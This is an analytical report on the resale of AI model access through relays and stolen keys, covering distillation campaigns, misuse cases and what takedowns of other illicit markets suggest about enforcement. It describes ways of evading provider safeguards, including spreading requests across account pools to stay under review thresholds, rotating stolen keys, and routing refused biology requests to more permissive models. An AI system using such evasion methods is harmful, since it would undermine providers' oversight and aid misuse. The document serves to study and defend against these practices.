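The participants were American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, who earned about $13 on average. Nearly 800 people took part, but about half of the groups lost at least one member and were excluded. Sellers could not change their names, no new sellers could enter, and buyers had nowhere else to go. The trade in AI access differs on all three points, and a banned seller there can return under a new name within days. Easy re-entry would weaken reputational penalties but also make buyers warier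 of newcomers.

The closest equivalent of a failed delivery is a provider revoking a credential that someone has just bought. The comparison fits sellers of whole accounts fairly well, because their customers lose what they paid for and may blame the seller. The effect is probably smaller than in the game, however, because customers know that OpenAI and Anthropic close accounts and may blame the provider instead. A seller can also keep the customer by replacing the account, for the price of a new one, whereas participants in the game had no refunds or replacements.

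Relays fit the comparison less well, because they can switch to another account when one closes. A relay with 50 accounts and a 20% chance of losing each one would lose about ten, and the chance of losing them all is practically zero. It could therefore survive a level of revocation that would ruin someone selling accounts one at a time. The largest seller in the game had a much weaker form of this advantage, so steady revocation could push customers from small sellers towards big relays. The game did not test what happens when many deliveries fail together, as they would if a provider closed most of a relay's accounts at once.

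Gallo and colleagues point out that a concentrated market gives investigators fewer and larger targets. That would help only if someone pursues them. Otherwise, the provider will have helped the big relays by removing their weakest competitors.

False reviews look even less promising for AI access than they did in the game. There, buyers learned the true quality after every purchase, so honest ratings were informative and worth corrupting. A relay's customers often can't tell which model answered, so their ratings are less informative and false ones would do less damage. Many customers can also try a relay for a few dollars and ignore the reviews. Published audits might do more, since they give buyers information they can't easily get themselves. Audits could reduce demand if they showed that most cheap relays cheat, or shift it to the honest relays if they named them. Wu and colleagues and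 Lin and colleagues kept the relays they tested anonymous, so buyers can't use either audit to choose one.

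## How resale weakens usage policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google enforce their usage policies partly by checking the content of each request and partly by knowing who sent it. Resale leaves the content checks mostly intact, but it weakens nearly every measure that depends on knowing the sender, because relays hide customers from providers.

### What providers lose sight of

| Enforcement relies on | Through a relay | With a stolen credential | What still helps |
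|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the customer | The account names a reseller, a victim or an invented person | The account names the victim | Checks on the content of each request |
| Knowing the country | The provider sees the relay's location | The thief may hide behind another address | Data on the networks that relays use |
| Linking requests over time | One customer's requests scatter and mix with other people's | The thief's requests mix with the owner's | Patterns across many accounts |
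| Suspending the offender | The relay switches to another account | The victim loses access, and the thief can try another key | Closing many linked accounts at once |

Identity matters most when a request is harmless from one person and dangerous from another. A company's security team has good reason to ask a model to find weaknesses in the company's own server, but a stranger doesn't. A provider can ask a direct customer where they work and whether they have permission. When requests come through a relay, the provider can question only the account holder. Identity checks also confirm only who opened an account, not who is using it. A stolen business key can be even more misleading, because its owner may have a long record of innocent use.

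Because a relay uses its own payment cards, phone numbers and internet address, a request from Shanghai can look as if it came from Singapore. Qian notes that Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026 and hints that hidden Chinese demand explains it, but the statistic is weak evidence by itself because Singapore also has a large technology industry. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides stronger evidence. In one case that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

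Some abuse becomes visible only over many requests. Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns across conversations, and according to Qian it exposed a network of accounts writing search-engine spam. A relay makes such abuse harder to detect. Suppose a provider reviews any account that sends five suspicious requests in a month. It would catch a direct customer who sent 60. If a relay spread those 60 at random over 50 accounts, each account would send about one, and most likely none would reach five. The provider would have to link the 50 accounts before it could count all 60.

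Providers sometimes have little history to search, because under a zero-data-retention arrangement they do not keep a customer's requests. Anthropic found a platform for life scientists, in countries Anthropic does not serve, that used a service with such an arrangement to hide its users' prompts.

Suspending accounts can achieve little. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts associated with the same platform and worked with partners to take down the relays behind them, but the operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the operator was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. The platform's users could still reach Claude through partners with zero-data-retention agreements.

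### Checks that still work

The provider runs the model, so it can still inspect every request that reaches it. A classifier, a program that screens requests and answers for forbidden content, can work without information about who sent them. Anthropic discovered the life-science platform because its biology classifier had blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicant wanted to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could help it spread and evade immunity.

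Strong safeguards on one model can also drive a customer to others. Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to collect answers about hacking from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up because of Fable's safeguards, then switched to two models it considered less protected, the older Claude Opus 4.6 and one from a rival laboratory. Zhipu could still get some of what it wanted from those models.

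A relay can make that switch automatically. The developer of the life-science platform built a fallback that sent sensitive biology requests to more permissive models. Before releasing a new version, the developer tested it with requests that Claude would normally refuse, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. A refusal still limits what Claude will do, but the customer may get an answer from another model without noticing.

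Model substitution also affects safety. Relays sometimes lowered a model's safety scores and sometimes nearly doubled them, according to SOCRadar's summary of the CISPA study. A provider's tests of its own model are therefore a poor guide to what a relay's customers receive.

Content checks are weakest when the text looks innocent. A studio in China accessed Claude through resellers to run more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 characters who talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The deception was in what the apps told their users, which a provider dealing directly with the studio would have had a better chance of finding out.

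The same problem is harder in biology. One customer of a relay used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The proposed research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, aimed to weaken the virus by deleting a gene, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. Anthropic's classifiers did not block the work. The account sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days, but the relay was using it to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, so that activity revealed little about this customer.

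Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably judge intent in highly technical fields, and that providers also need information about the account and the institution behind it. A relay removes this information. Resale therefore does the most damage in fields where the same answer could help a vaccine researcher or a weapons programme, and matters much less for requests that a provider would refuse from anyone.

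Providers can recover some of what they lose by looking for patterns across an account pool. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the company linked a group of accounts to DeepSeek partly because they shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. The February issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how Google recognised, in real time, a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Very large campaigns like these repeat themselves, but a person who asks five dangerous questions through a busy relay leaves much less of a pattern to detect.

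### Hacking on other people's accounts

Criminals sold access to commercial models before relays became a large business. In *Malla* (2024), Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University studied 212 services that used language models for crimes such as writing malware and phishing emails. They identified eight underlying models. Some services ran on uncensored open models, while others used commercial APIs with prompts that bypassed the safeguards. The models in the study are long out of date, but criminals still use commercial APIs this way. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to run its own model, relied partly on commercial ones.

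Buyers of a newer kind of tool supply the stolen access themselves. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, October 2026) reports that Bitsight, a security vendor that followed 16 criminal forums from February to August, found a seller offering software that looks for weaknesses in other people's systems without human direction. The buyer provides stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys and a list of targets, and the keys' owners pay for the attacks.

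The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify the figures, and a seller has an incentive to inflate them. Pogorelec also writes that the setup sidesteps the provider's safety training, but a stolen key alone cannot do that, because the request still goes to the same model, which may refuse it. The stolen key lets the attacker avoid paying for the requests and shifts blame for them to the key's owner.

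Anthropic has better evidence of what attackers do with stolen keys, since it can examine their requests. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. They took about 140,000 records from one political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Their software switched between keys so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

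Associates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one stolen key for about three weeks, breaking into a French retail chain and testing another company's defences. A Russian-speaking group stole keys from an AI company and switched to using them for its own attacks, then tried the same methods on about 30 AI companies in four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

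These cases are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen, since Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel examples, not typical ones. The attackers also stole many of the keys themselves, so closing a reseller would not have stopped them. Theft does link these attacks to resale, though. Anthropic reports that criminal groups sell stolen keys and session tokens to brokers, who supply both fraudulent resellers and hackers.

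Misuse was sometimes part of what customers paid for. Microsoft, for example, sued the Storm-2139 network for reselling stolen access that people used to make abusive images.

Government-linked hackers have adopted the software of the trade. The May issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two groups connected to China:

- UNC6201 tried to use a public program that registers premium AI accounts in bulk and cancels them immediately.
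- UNC5673, which has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used open-source relay software to combine several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts.

The evidence shows that relay software is useful to people who want to hide from providers, even if they have no interest in selling anything. But UNC5673 ran its own account pool, so it was not a reseller's customer, and Google does not say that the group carried out any particular attack through the pool.

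Some skilled attackers avoid commercial models. Pogorelec reports that mentions of open models rose sharply on the forums Bitsight followed. Nobody checks the requests or closes the account of someone running such a model on a rented server. According to SiliconANGLE, Google suspects that another China-linked group, UNC6508, ran open models inside hacked cloud accounts, where providers could not see its prompts. Shutting down every relay would therefore still leave these attackers an alternative. However, the Russian-speaking group's pursuit of an unreleased Claude model suggests that some attackers still want the most capable models.

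### When the owner takes the blame

Requests made with a stolen key appear under the name of the person or company that owns it. In the ShinyHunters case, Anthropic's account records would have pointed first to another of the group's victims. Kirk warns that stolen AI access makes malicious activity much harder for investigators to trace to its source.

Owners can lose a lot even if nobody suspects them. Okta mentions an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen key. It also says some providers respond to signs of theft by logging the user out and removing their payment card. This limits the bill but also stops the owner's work. A company that runs a product on the stolen key may have to choose between letting the thief continue for an hour and cutting off its customers.

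An owner who discovers the theft may be able to show what happened, because the provider can compare the times, addresses and subjects of the requests with the owner's normal use. A law firm's account would look stolen if it suddenly started scanning a foreign retailer's servers. The comparison is harder when the owner is a software company and the thief is also writing code, or when the thief imitates the owner's normal use, as the French-speaking hacktivist did. The bills that owners face are well documented, but there is much less evidence about what happens to owners whom a provider or the police wrongly suspect.

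People looking for cheap access can also have their own accounts stolen. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold discounted access to "Claude" but gave customers a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports a similar trick by UNC6993, one of the groups in Google's November 2026 report. UNC6993 used a fake application page for a group of AI users to persuade visitors to hand over their session tokens. Someone looking for a cheaper account could then be held responsible for how a stranger uses their existing one.

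### Distillation through shared account pools

Distillation is the best-documented large-scale use of relays. Anthropic reported on 23 February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which would not look unusual for a programmer who used Claude regularly.

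The laboratories bought access from commercial relays. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic still recognised the distillation because similar prompts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which few groups of unconnected customers would do together.

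The White House memo of 23 April called the Chinese campaigns "industrial-scale". Qian objected that the memo and Anthropic had both misread a much larger market. The objection was reasonable at the time, and Anthropic's finding that one network mixed the two kinds of customer partly supported it.

Anthropic's September report makes the laboratories look much more important than Qian suggested. It attributes new campaigns to seven Chinese companies:

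| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime and MiniMax | No total given | No period given |

At its peak, Alibaba collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account. The figures cover different periods, so they cannot be ranked by speed, and some of the increase since February may reflect better detection. Anthropic competes with these companies and has lobbied for tighter export controls on China, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But it gives specific account counts and methods, and hobbyists looking for a discount probably don't account for activity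 on this scale.

The same report supports Qian's account of how the market works. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company. The relay sells only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax runs it to collect customers' exchanges for training.

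SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from applications and routing services. When Qian wrote, the sale of logs by intermediaries was only a rumour among Chinese developers. The SenseTime purchases are the strongest evidence so far that some intermediaries do sell them, though they do not show how many relays do so. An ordinary developer can therefore contribute to distillation without knowing it, and a provider would find nothing suspicious in the developer's requests.

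Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests and returned Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. One user, who Anthropic believes was probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded records from surveillance cameras to check whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic's usage policy could not have deterred this user, who thought they were using Kimi.

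### How much of the use is harmful

The main objection to treating resale as a safety problem is that most buyers just want a model that is cheaper or available in their region. Qian's description of the buyers and the academic papers that Zhang and colleagues found both suggest this. On this view, most buyers evade the usage policy only as a by-product of getting around prices and regional blocks, and the criminals are a small group who would find another way to get access.

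Nobody has measured the share. The closest thing to a sample is Anthropic's review of 30 days of activity connected with state institutions in countries it regards as adversaries. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That supports the objection, but the review covered institutions, not relay customers, and some of the users had reached Claude without relays. Anthropic's published cases suggest the opposite because it selected them for being serious. Vendors' forum studies count advertisements and discussions, so they don't measure the share either.

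The answer also depends on what one counts. Nearly every customer in China breaks Anthropic's regional rule, whatever they ask the model. Counting customers who commit crimes would probably give a very small number. Counting requests could give a much larger number, because a laboratory distilling a model sends far more requests than a student does. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges over three months come to about 1.6 million a day. If relays handled an invented total of 20 million requests a day, Alibaba alone would account for 8% of them.

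Losing enforcement matters even if only a small share of a relay's customers are harmful. Suppose a relay has 1,000 customers and five of them are planning fraud or attacks. The other 995 pay for the account pool and produce most of the traffic, which makes the five harder to find. Closing the relay would cut off 995 people who have harmed nobody, but if the provider leaves it open, it can act against the five only when a particular request reveals what they are doing.

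The objection is stronger as an argument about which harms resale adds. Some attackers steal their own keys, some government-linked groups run their own pools, and skilled criminals can use open models. Resale probably matters most to people who can do none of these things and would otherwise need an account in their own name, such as the dating-app studio or a banned customer. Resale contributes more clearly to distillation, because the laboratories needed thousands of accounts and got many of them from commercial relays, where ordinary customers' traffic helped hide theirs.

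## Takedowns and where the trade goes next

A takedown is the forced closure of part of an illicit trade. Police usually carry it out with help from the companies that host the websites, but a company can also act through a civil court or under its own rules. Few takedowns have targeted AI resellers, and no published study measures their effect on sales. The careful measurements come from other trades, mainly cyberattacks for hire, drugs and stolen data.

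The effect depends partly on what is removed.

| Target | What buyers lose | What usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| Forum or marketplace | The place where they find and compare sellers | The sellers, their stock and their private contacts |
| Shop or relay server | The service and any balance they had prepaid | The suppliers and copies of the software |
| Domain (a website's address) | The address | The operator, the server and the stock |
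| Operator | The person who ran the service | Colleagues, and anyone with a copy of the data |

A takedown can cause displacement, where the trade moves to other sites or sellers without shrinking. It can also deter people, who stop trading or never start because the risk looks higher. Or it can cause a lasting loss of trust, where people still want to trade but no longer believe a site or seller is safe, so they trade less or only with people they know.

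Sellers do not always move elsewhere after a takedown. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) reviews theories in which offenders weigh the effort, risk and reward in their immediate surroundings. On that view, a seller moves if moving is easy and the business is still profitable.

### Half a market closed in one day

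The best evidence comes from booters, websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. These attacks flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Plans start at a few dollars, and about $20 a month buys unlimited use. Like relays, booters sell cheap subscriptions, and some resell other operators' capacity. Many customers wrongly think the service is legal.

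On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023 American authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) and the Dutch police also took part in the campaign.

Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath*. The seized domains led visitors to a page that the researchers hosted, so they could count every visit. For sites the police had not seized, they used estimates from the web analytics company Similarweb. Some of the researchers had helped the police choose targets by testing and ranking booters, but their paper did not make the operation look especially successful.

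| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that came back | 25 | 11 |
| Median time until return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to reopening | 8 hours | 2 hours |

The 23 booters that never returned are the clearest sign of deterrence. Two of their operators announced that they were giving up and tried to sell their code or find freelance work, and the rest left quietly. All the booters seized in May came back, but most belonged to operators who had kept going after an earlier seizure. Those operators were probably more committed than average, so the May result does not show that a second seizure always deters less.

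The booters that returned lost most of their visitors. Before December, the sites that police later seized received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, while their replacements settled at roughly 5,000. Vu and colleagues describe this as a fall of 80–90%, although their rounded counts give 75–80%. A customer who had not joined a booter's chat channel might never have learned its new address, and search engines had removed most booters from their results.

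The number of attacks recovered much faster. Vu and colleagues counted attacks using two networks of decoy machines (Hopscotch and AmpPot), alerts that the security company NETSCOUT collects from its customers, and the totals that booters published on their own websites. They fitted a statistical model to each source to allow for trends and the time of year. The last two columns of this table show the models' coefficients converted into percentages.

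| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the December seizures | Estimated effect of the seizures | Estimated effect of Christmas 2021, with no takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | +24%, not statistically significant |
| NETSCOUT, attacks of the type booters favour | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | −9%, not statistically significant |

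All four sources show a drop in December, which lasted at most about six weeks. None shows a statistically significant effect from the May seizures. Even the December result is less certain, because two of the sources had dropped about as much the previous Christmas without any takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound on the police's contribution.

Even if attacks had stayed 30% below normal for the full six weeks before returning to normal, the police would have prevented only about 3.5% of a year's attacks. But booters do the most harm during school holidays, so a short drop at Christmas prevents more harm than the same drop at other times of year.

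The demand moved to other suppliers. Two big booters that accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks survived both rounds, and small new ones opened. After police seized 15 booters in 2018, the market became more concentrated because the largest survivor absorbed much of the lost business. This time the market stayed scattered, as the big booters mostly kept growing as before and no newcomer captured a large share.

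### Warnings and decoys

The booter campaign also targeted customers directly. The NCA set up fake booters that let people register and then displayed a warning. The sites drew 7,001 visits in the two months around the December seizures, peaking at 1,234 on 30 December. Interest faded after about a week. The NCA revealed in March 2023 that it ran the sites, and people on Hack Forums, a popular forum for beginner hackers, began warning one another about traps.

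Vu and colleagues read 1,704 posts from that forum. Five years earlier, users had often dismissed the British police as incapable. Now some feared arrest, and few still said booters were legal. The change is real, but it rests on few posts, and several other police operations took place during those years.

An earlier British campaign provides stronger evidence that warnings can work. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA bought search advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for DDoS services that such attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped, and later campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

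The comparison with other countries makes it less likely that the British result was a coincidence. Similar advertisements might deter a developer in London who thinks a discounted Claude website is an authorised seller, but they would have much less effect on a developer in Shanghai who uses a relay because Anthropic does not allow access from China.

### Who moves, and how fast

Dark-web markets are websites that sell drugs, stolen cards and other illegal goods to people who connect through anonymising software. They usually take Bitcoin, whose transactions anyone can read. ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues used those records in *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) to follow customers and sellers through 24 closures. Police raids caused nine of the closures. Twelve were exit scams, in which the operators disappeared with their users' money, and the other three were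 voluntary.

On average, one surviving market attracted 66.1% of the people who moved in the first week, with a spread of 16.1 percentage points. That figure counts people rather than the value of their trade, so reading it as a share of sales would greatly overestimate how much business one rival gains. The most popular destination's share of all dark-market trade roughly doubled to 27% within about six days.

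Total trade recovered within nine days on average, and within three days in the typical case. Five days after a closure, the number of regular users active on another market had reached 85% of the number expected without a closure. Trade recovered much faster than it did after the booter seizures, probably because a closed market usually left several working rivals, whereas the FBI removed half of all booters on one day.

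The people who moved had a median volume of $3,883 across all transactions, compared with $387 for those who did not. Closures therefore remove many small users but little of the money. Part of the difference in volume may come from the method, since someone who buys once a year is unlikely to appear on another market within days, even if the closure did not deter them.

The method also makes it hard to identify individual users. The researchers used software that groups Bitcoin addresses into probable users, but they had no complete list of real owners to check the groups against. Anyone who switched to another currency would seem to have stopped trading. Even with these errors, which would make displacement look smaller than it was, the nine-day recovery is hard to explain unless most of the valuable customers moved.

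When a market closes, sellers with established names have the strongest reason to move to another. *Early warning signals for predicting cryptomarket vendor success* (2023) cites research showing that mainly successful, well-regarded sellers migrate and keep their identity. In *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors*, Waldner and Moeller explain the timing of moves after the closure of Flugsvamp 3.0, a Swedish drug market. Popular sellers lose more sales with each day of delay, while less popular ones can wait to see where everyone else goes.

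A seller can carry a reputation to a new site by signing messages with a cryptographic key that buyers already know. After the FBI seized Silk Road in October 2013, buyers used such signatures to confirm they had found the same sellers on other markets. *Online Black-Markets*, a study of the trade's infrastructure, notes that six other markets were running before the seizure and that many Silk Road sellers already used them.

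The practice had become routine by June 2025, when Archetyp, another drug market, went offline. Its sellers reappeared on forums within hours with proof of identity, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *An archetypal drug market*. Many started moving to Abacus and TorZon. In this trade, a seller's reputation is tied more to their key than to the website, so closing the website does little damage to it.

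### Operation Bayonet turned displacement into a trap

In 2017, American and Dutch police planned a takedown expecting users to move to another market. The FBI closed AlphaBay, the largest dark-web market, on 5 July. The Dutch police had secretly taken control of Hansa, a rival, and kept it running while AlphaBay's users arrived. They closed it on 20 July and revealed the operation. A presentation on the research, published by the Council of Europe, describes displacement as the operation's intended effect, which set it apart from earlier ones.

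*Lost in the Dream* (Van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) compares details such as usernames and registration dates to see which sellers kept their old identities when they then moved to Dream Market, a third site. TNW (2017) reported that 54% of the sellers identified as coming from AlphaBay or Hansa had not changed their username or key. Van Wegberg told TNW that this pattern changed strikingly after police publicised the sting, and pointed to sellers who started over on Dream Market.

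A new identity protects a seller from police who hold the old market's records, but the seller loses every past rating, which does more lasting harm than a few days offline. The 54% figure probably misses some of the most careful sellers, because someone who changed every identifying detail would look like a newcomer. It also covers only sellers who moved to Dream Market.

The wider trade continued after Bayonet. ElBahrawy and colleagues found that weekly trade grew overall from 2014 until late 2018, despite repeated closures. Bayonet is therefore better evidence that police can damage sellers' identities than that they can reduce total sales.

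### Forums that close and reopen

Forums combine a marketplace with a community, so a replacement has to attract members as well as sellers. According to Sophos' *Taking the shine off BreachForums*, RaidForums, a site for trading stolen data, opened in 2015 and had over 530,000 users at its peak. British police arrested its founder in January 2022, and the site went offline in February. BreachForums soon replaced it and inherited many of its users.

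The FBI took BreachForums down in March 2023 after arresting its founder, and again in 2024 with Europol, the European Union's police agency. ITPro's *Third time lucky* notes that the site was back within days of the 2024 action, while other forums appeared. The FBI seized it again in 2025.

In *BreachHydra*, Brockhoff, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) analysed a leaked copy of BreachForums' 2022 database and pages from a later successor. They found that members hosted much of the stolen data elsewhere, so it remained available and people reposted it on the next forum. The forum's main sellers generally hid their identities well. Brockhoff and colleagues conclude that arresting the people who run forums is not enough.

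Rival forums can also gain when a forum closes. *How DarkForums filled the gap left by defunct hacking forum BreachForums* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reports that DarkForums grew 600% between April and June 2025, according to the threat intelligence company KELA. Police arrested several BreachForums leaders only in June, so the arrests cannot explain the growth before then. The percentage may also be large because DarkForums started small.

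Later successors had trouble keeping their members' trust. According to KELA, the administrator of one BreachForums successor attempted an exit scam in March 2026. The forum vanished five days later, a relaunch failed, and the whole moderation team resigned. Former moderators then opened a new forum and transferred members' accounts, ranks and credits from the old one, so members kept their standing.

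In January 2025, Operation Talent targeted Cracked and Nulled, two forums for hacking tools and stolen accounts. German authorities led it, with support from eight countries and Europol. Infosecurity Magazine's *International Operation Dismantles Cracked and Nulled Cybercrime Hubs* lists 17 servers, 12 domains and 50 devices among the seizures. The servers held the email addresses, IP addresses and messages of about 10 million users. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that the founders appeared to run an internet provider and two e-commerce platforms quite openly, which made them easier to find than most forum operators.

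A year later, Radware (2026), a security vendor, collected posts from a working Cracked forum and from BreachForums. The closures were therefore not permanent, but the posts don't show whether the reopened sites were as busy as before. The records could have longer effects than the closures, because police can use them to identify sellers and buyers who relied on fake names.

An arrest can create more suspicion among forum members than a website closure. In July 2025, Ukrainian police arrested a man they believed to be the long-standing administrator of XSS, a Russian-language forum with nearly 51,000 members. *XSS Forum Takedown Results in Cybercriminal Migration to DamageLib, Study Says* (Apostol, 2025) reports that members distrusted what remained of the site and that many moved to a new forum called DamageLib. According to the security vendor Rapid7, members usually scatter after such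 episodes and speculate about who has been compromised, then smaller groups form with stricter admission.

Smaller, stricter groups would probably reduce casual trade while making the remaining traders harder to monitor. Rapid7 offers no measure of sales, and security vendors tend to track the most serious criminals, so neither effect is established.

### Cases involving AI access

Microsoft brought the clearest legal case against AI resellers. In December 2024 it sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of using keys stolen from its customers to enter its Azure OpenAI service, bypassing the limits on image generation, and selling access to others. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft also cut off the group's access and strengthened its safeguards.

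In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants in a network it calls Storm-2139 and said they were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said that members had started guessing which of them were the unnamed defendants, that some had published personal details about Microsoft's lawyers, and that others had written to those lawyers to blame fellow members. Similar suspicion followed the XSS arrest.

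Microsoft's account is good evidence that a lawsuit can disrupt one group, though Microsoft had an interest in presenting the case as a success and published no before-and-after figures for stolen use. The trade as a whole kept growing. Google's 2026 investigations found larger thefts by other groups, and the Chinese relays had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

The life-science platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 was back within days, which is more direct evidence of displacement. One case cannot establish a typical recovery time, but it is consistent with how quickly booters returned.

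When Okta reported Poison Claude to Cloudflare, Cloudflare put a warning in front of one domain but left a second alone. Okta also told Amazon and Google about the apparent abuse of their credit programmes, and submitted the sites' addresses to services that collect abuse reports. Okta does not say whether Amazon or Google closed any accounts.

In the booter seizures, Cloudflare helped the police suspend domains and redirect visitors. The police had bought attacks to confirm what each site sold and then followed a legal procedure. Okta had a report and some screenshots, which may be a weaker basis for cutting off a customer. Cloudflare might also have seen the second domain as an ordinary software service, since a relay's public pages can look much like those of a lawful gateway.

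Companies can act without a court order, but the results may not last. In 2022 several companies tried to remove Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, from the internet. *No Easy Way Out* (2023), by Vu, Alice Hutchings and Ross Anderson, found that discussion moved mainly to the forum's own Telegram channels rather than to a rival forum. At times that autumn, the forum and its channels together carried more messages than the forum had before the disruption. The site recovered after a few months. Relay customers lack the attachment to a community that Kiwi Farms members had, but they can also use a chat channel to find a service's new address.

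### American law and sellers in China

Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argue that Washington does not need new laws to pursue the resellers. They describe sellers who advertise on GitHub, an American website, as well as on Taobao and Telegram, and who send requests to American companies through accounts registered abroad. A seller in Beijing therefore depends on American companies, which American courts can order to act.

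The legal case against a relay is strongest when its access is stolen. Microsoft based its lawsuit partly on computer fraud and racketeering laws, and the same arguments could apply to a relay that knowingly runs on stolen keys. The case is weaker against relays that run on farmed free credit, and weakest against those that only share paid subscriptions.

Winning in court also does not necessarily stop the seller. Tremblay, writing in the *William & Mary Law Review* about hackers backed by the Chinese state, finds that computer and wire fraud charges face jurisdictional obstacles and that existing legal tools have had limited success. Resellers work for themselves, so they may fear financial losses or travel restrictions more than state hackers do, but an American court still cannot make the Chinese police arrest them.

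Export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to other countries, fit the problem poorly. An essay in the Harvard Law Review's blog discusses whether access to an AI model's answers counts as an export. The Commerce Department's export office has said that potential access does not count as a release, and the answers a future user will request do not exist yet. The department could list the models as controlled items, but in May 2025 it rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That category would not have fitted relay customers well either, because they receive answers and never the weights.

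Sanctions that name individual resellers can also go out of date quickly. The Atlantic Council compares AI with the spyware industry, where companies change their ownership and structure faster than governments update lists of restricted firms. It recommends rules that cover the whole market, including subsidiaries and resellers. If Qian is right that a relay costs about $140 to set up, its operator can change its name much more cheaply than a spyware company can.

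Broad demand also limits what prosecutions can achieve. Another Lawfare article points out that AI companies seeking training data are only some of the customers who finance the trade. Even if prosecutors won a case against a laboratory's supplier, the other customers would still look for a new supplier.

Chinese authorities have powers that American courts lack, and could use them against relays that skip the required filing. Stricter enforcement could shrink the open trade on WeChat and Taobao, but Beijing would have to decide that enforcing its own rules matters more than letting its developers use American models.

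### How a relay differs from a forum

Closing a forum separates buyers from sellers for a while. A relay's customers, however, already have a supplier and need a working address with enough accounts behind it. If police seize only the domain, the operator still has the accounts. Booter operators announced new domains on Telegram and compensated customers with extra days of service, and relay operators could do the same.

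An operator who comes back after a takedown may still lose most of their income. A hypothetical relay with 300 customers earns $3,000 a month. If only a fifth of them, the share implied by the booters' visitor numbers, follow it to a new address, its income falls to $600. The lost $2,400 a month far exceeds the cost of a new domain. But the other 240 customers would probably buy from another relay, so total use might barely change.

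The comparison is uncertain because website visits are a poor guide to relay use. A programming assistant sends requests directly to the relay, and its user may not open the relay's website for weeks. If the relay's address were seized, that user would notice as soon as the program stopped working, and a prepaid balance would give them a reason to look for the new address. A relay might therefore keep more of its customers than a booter did.

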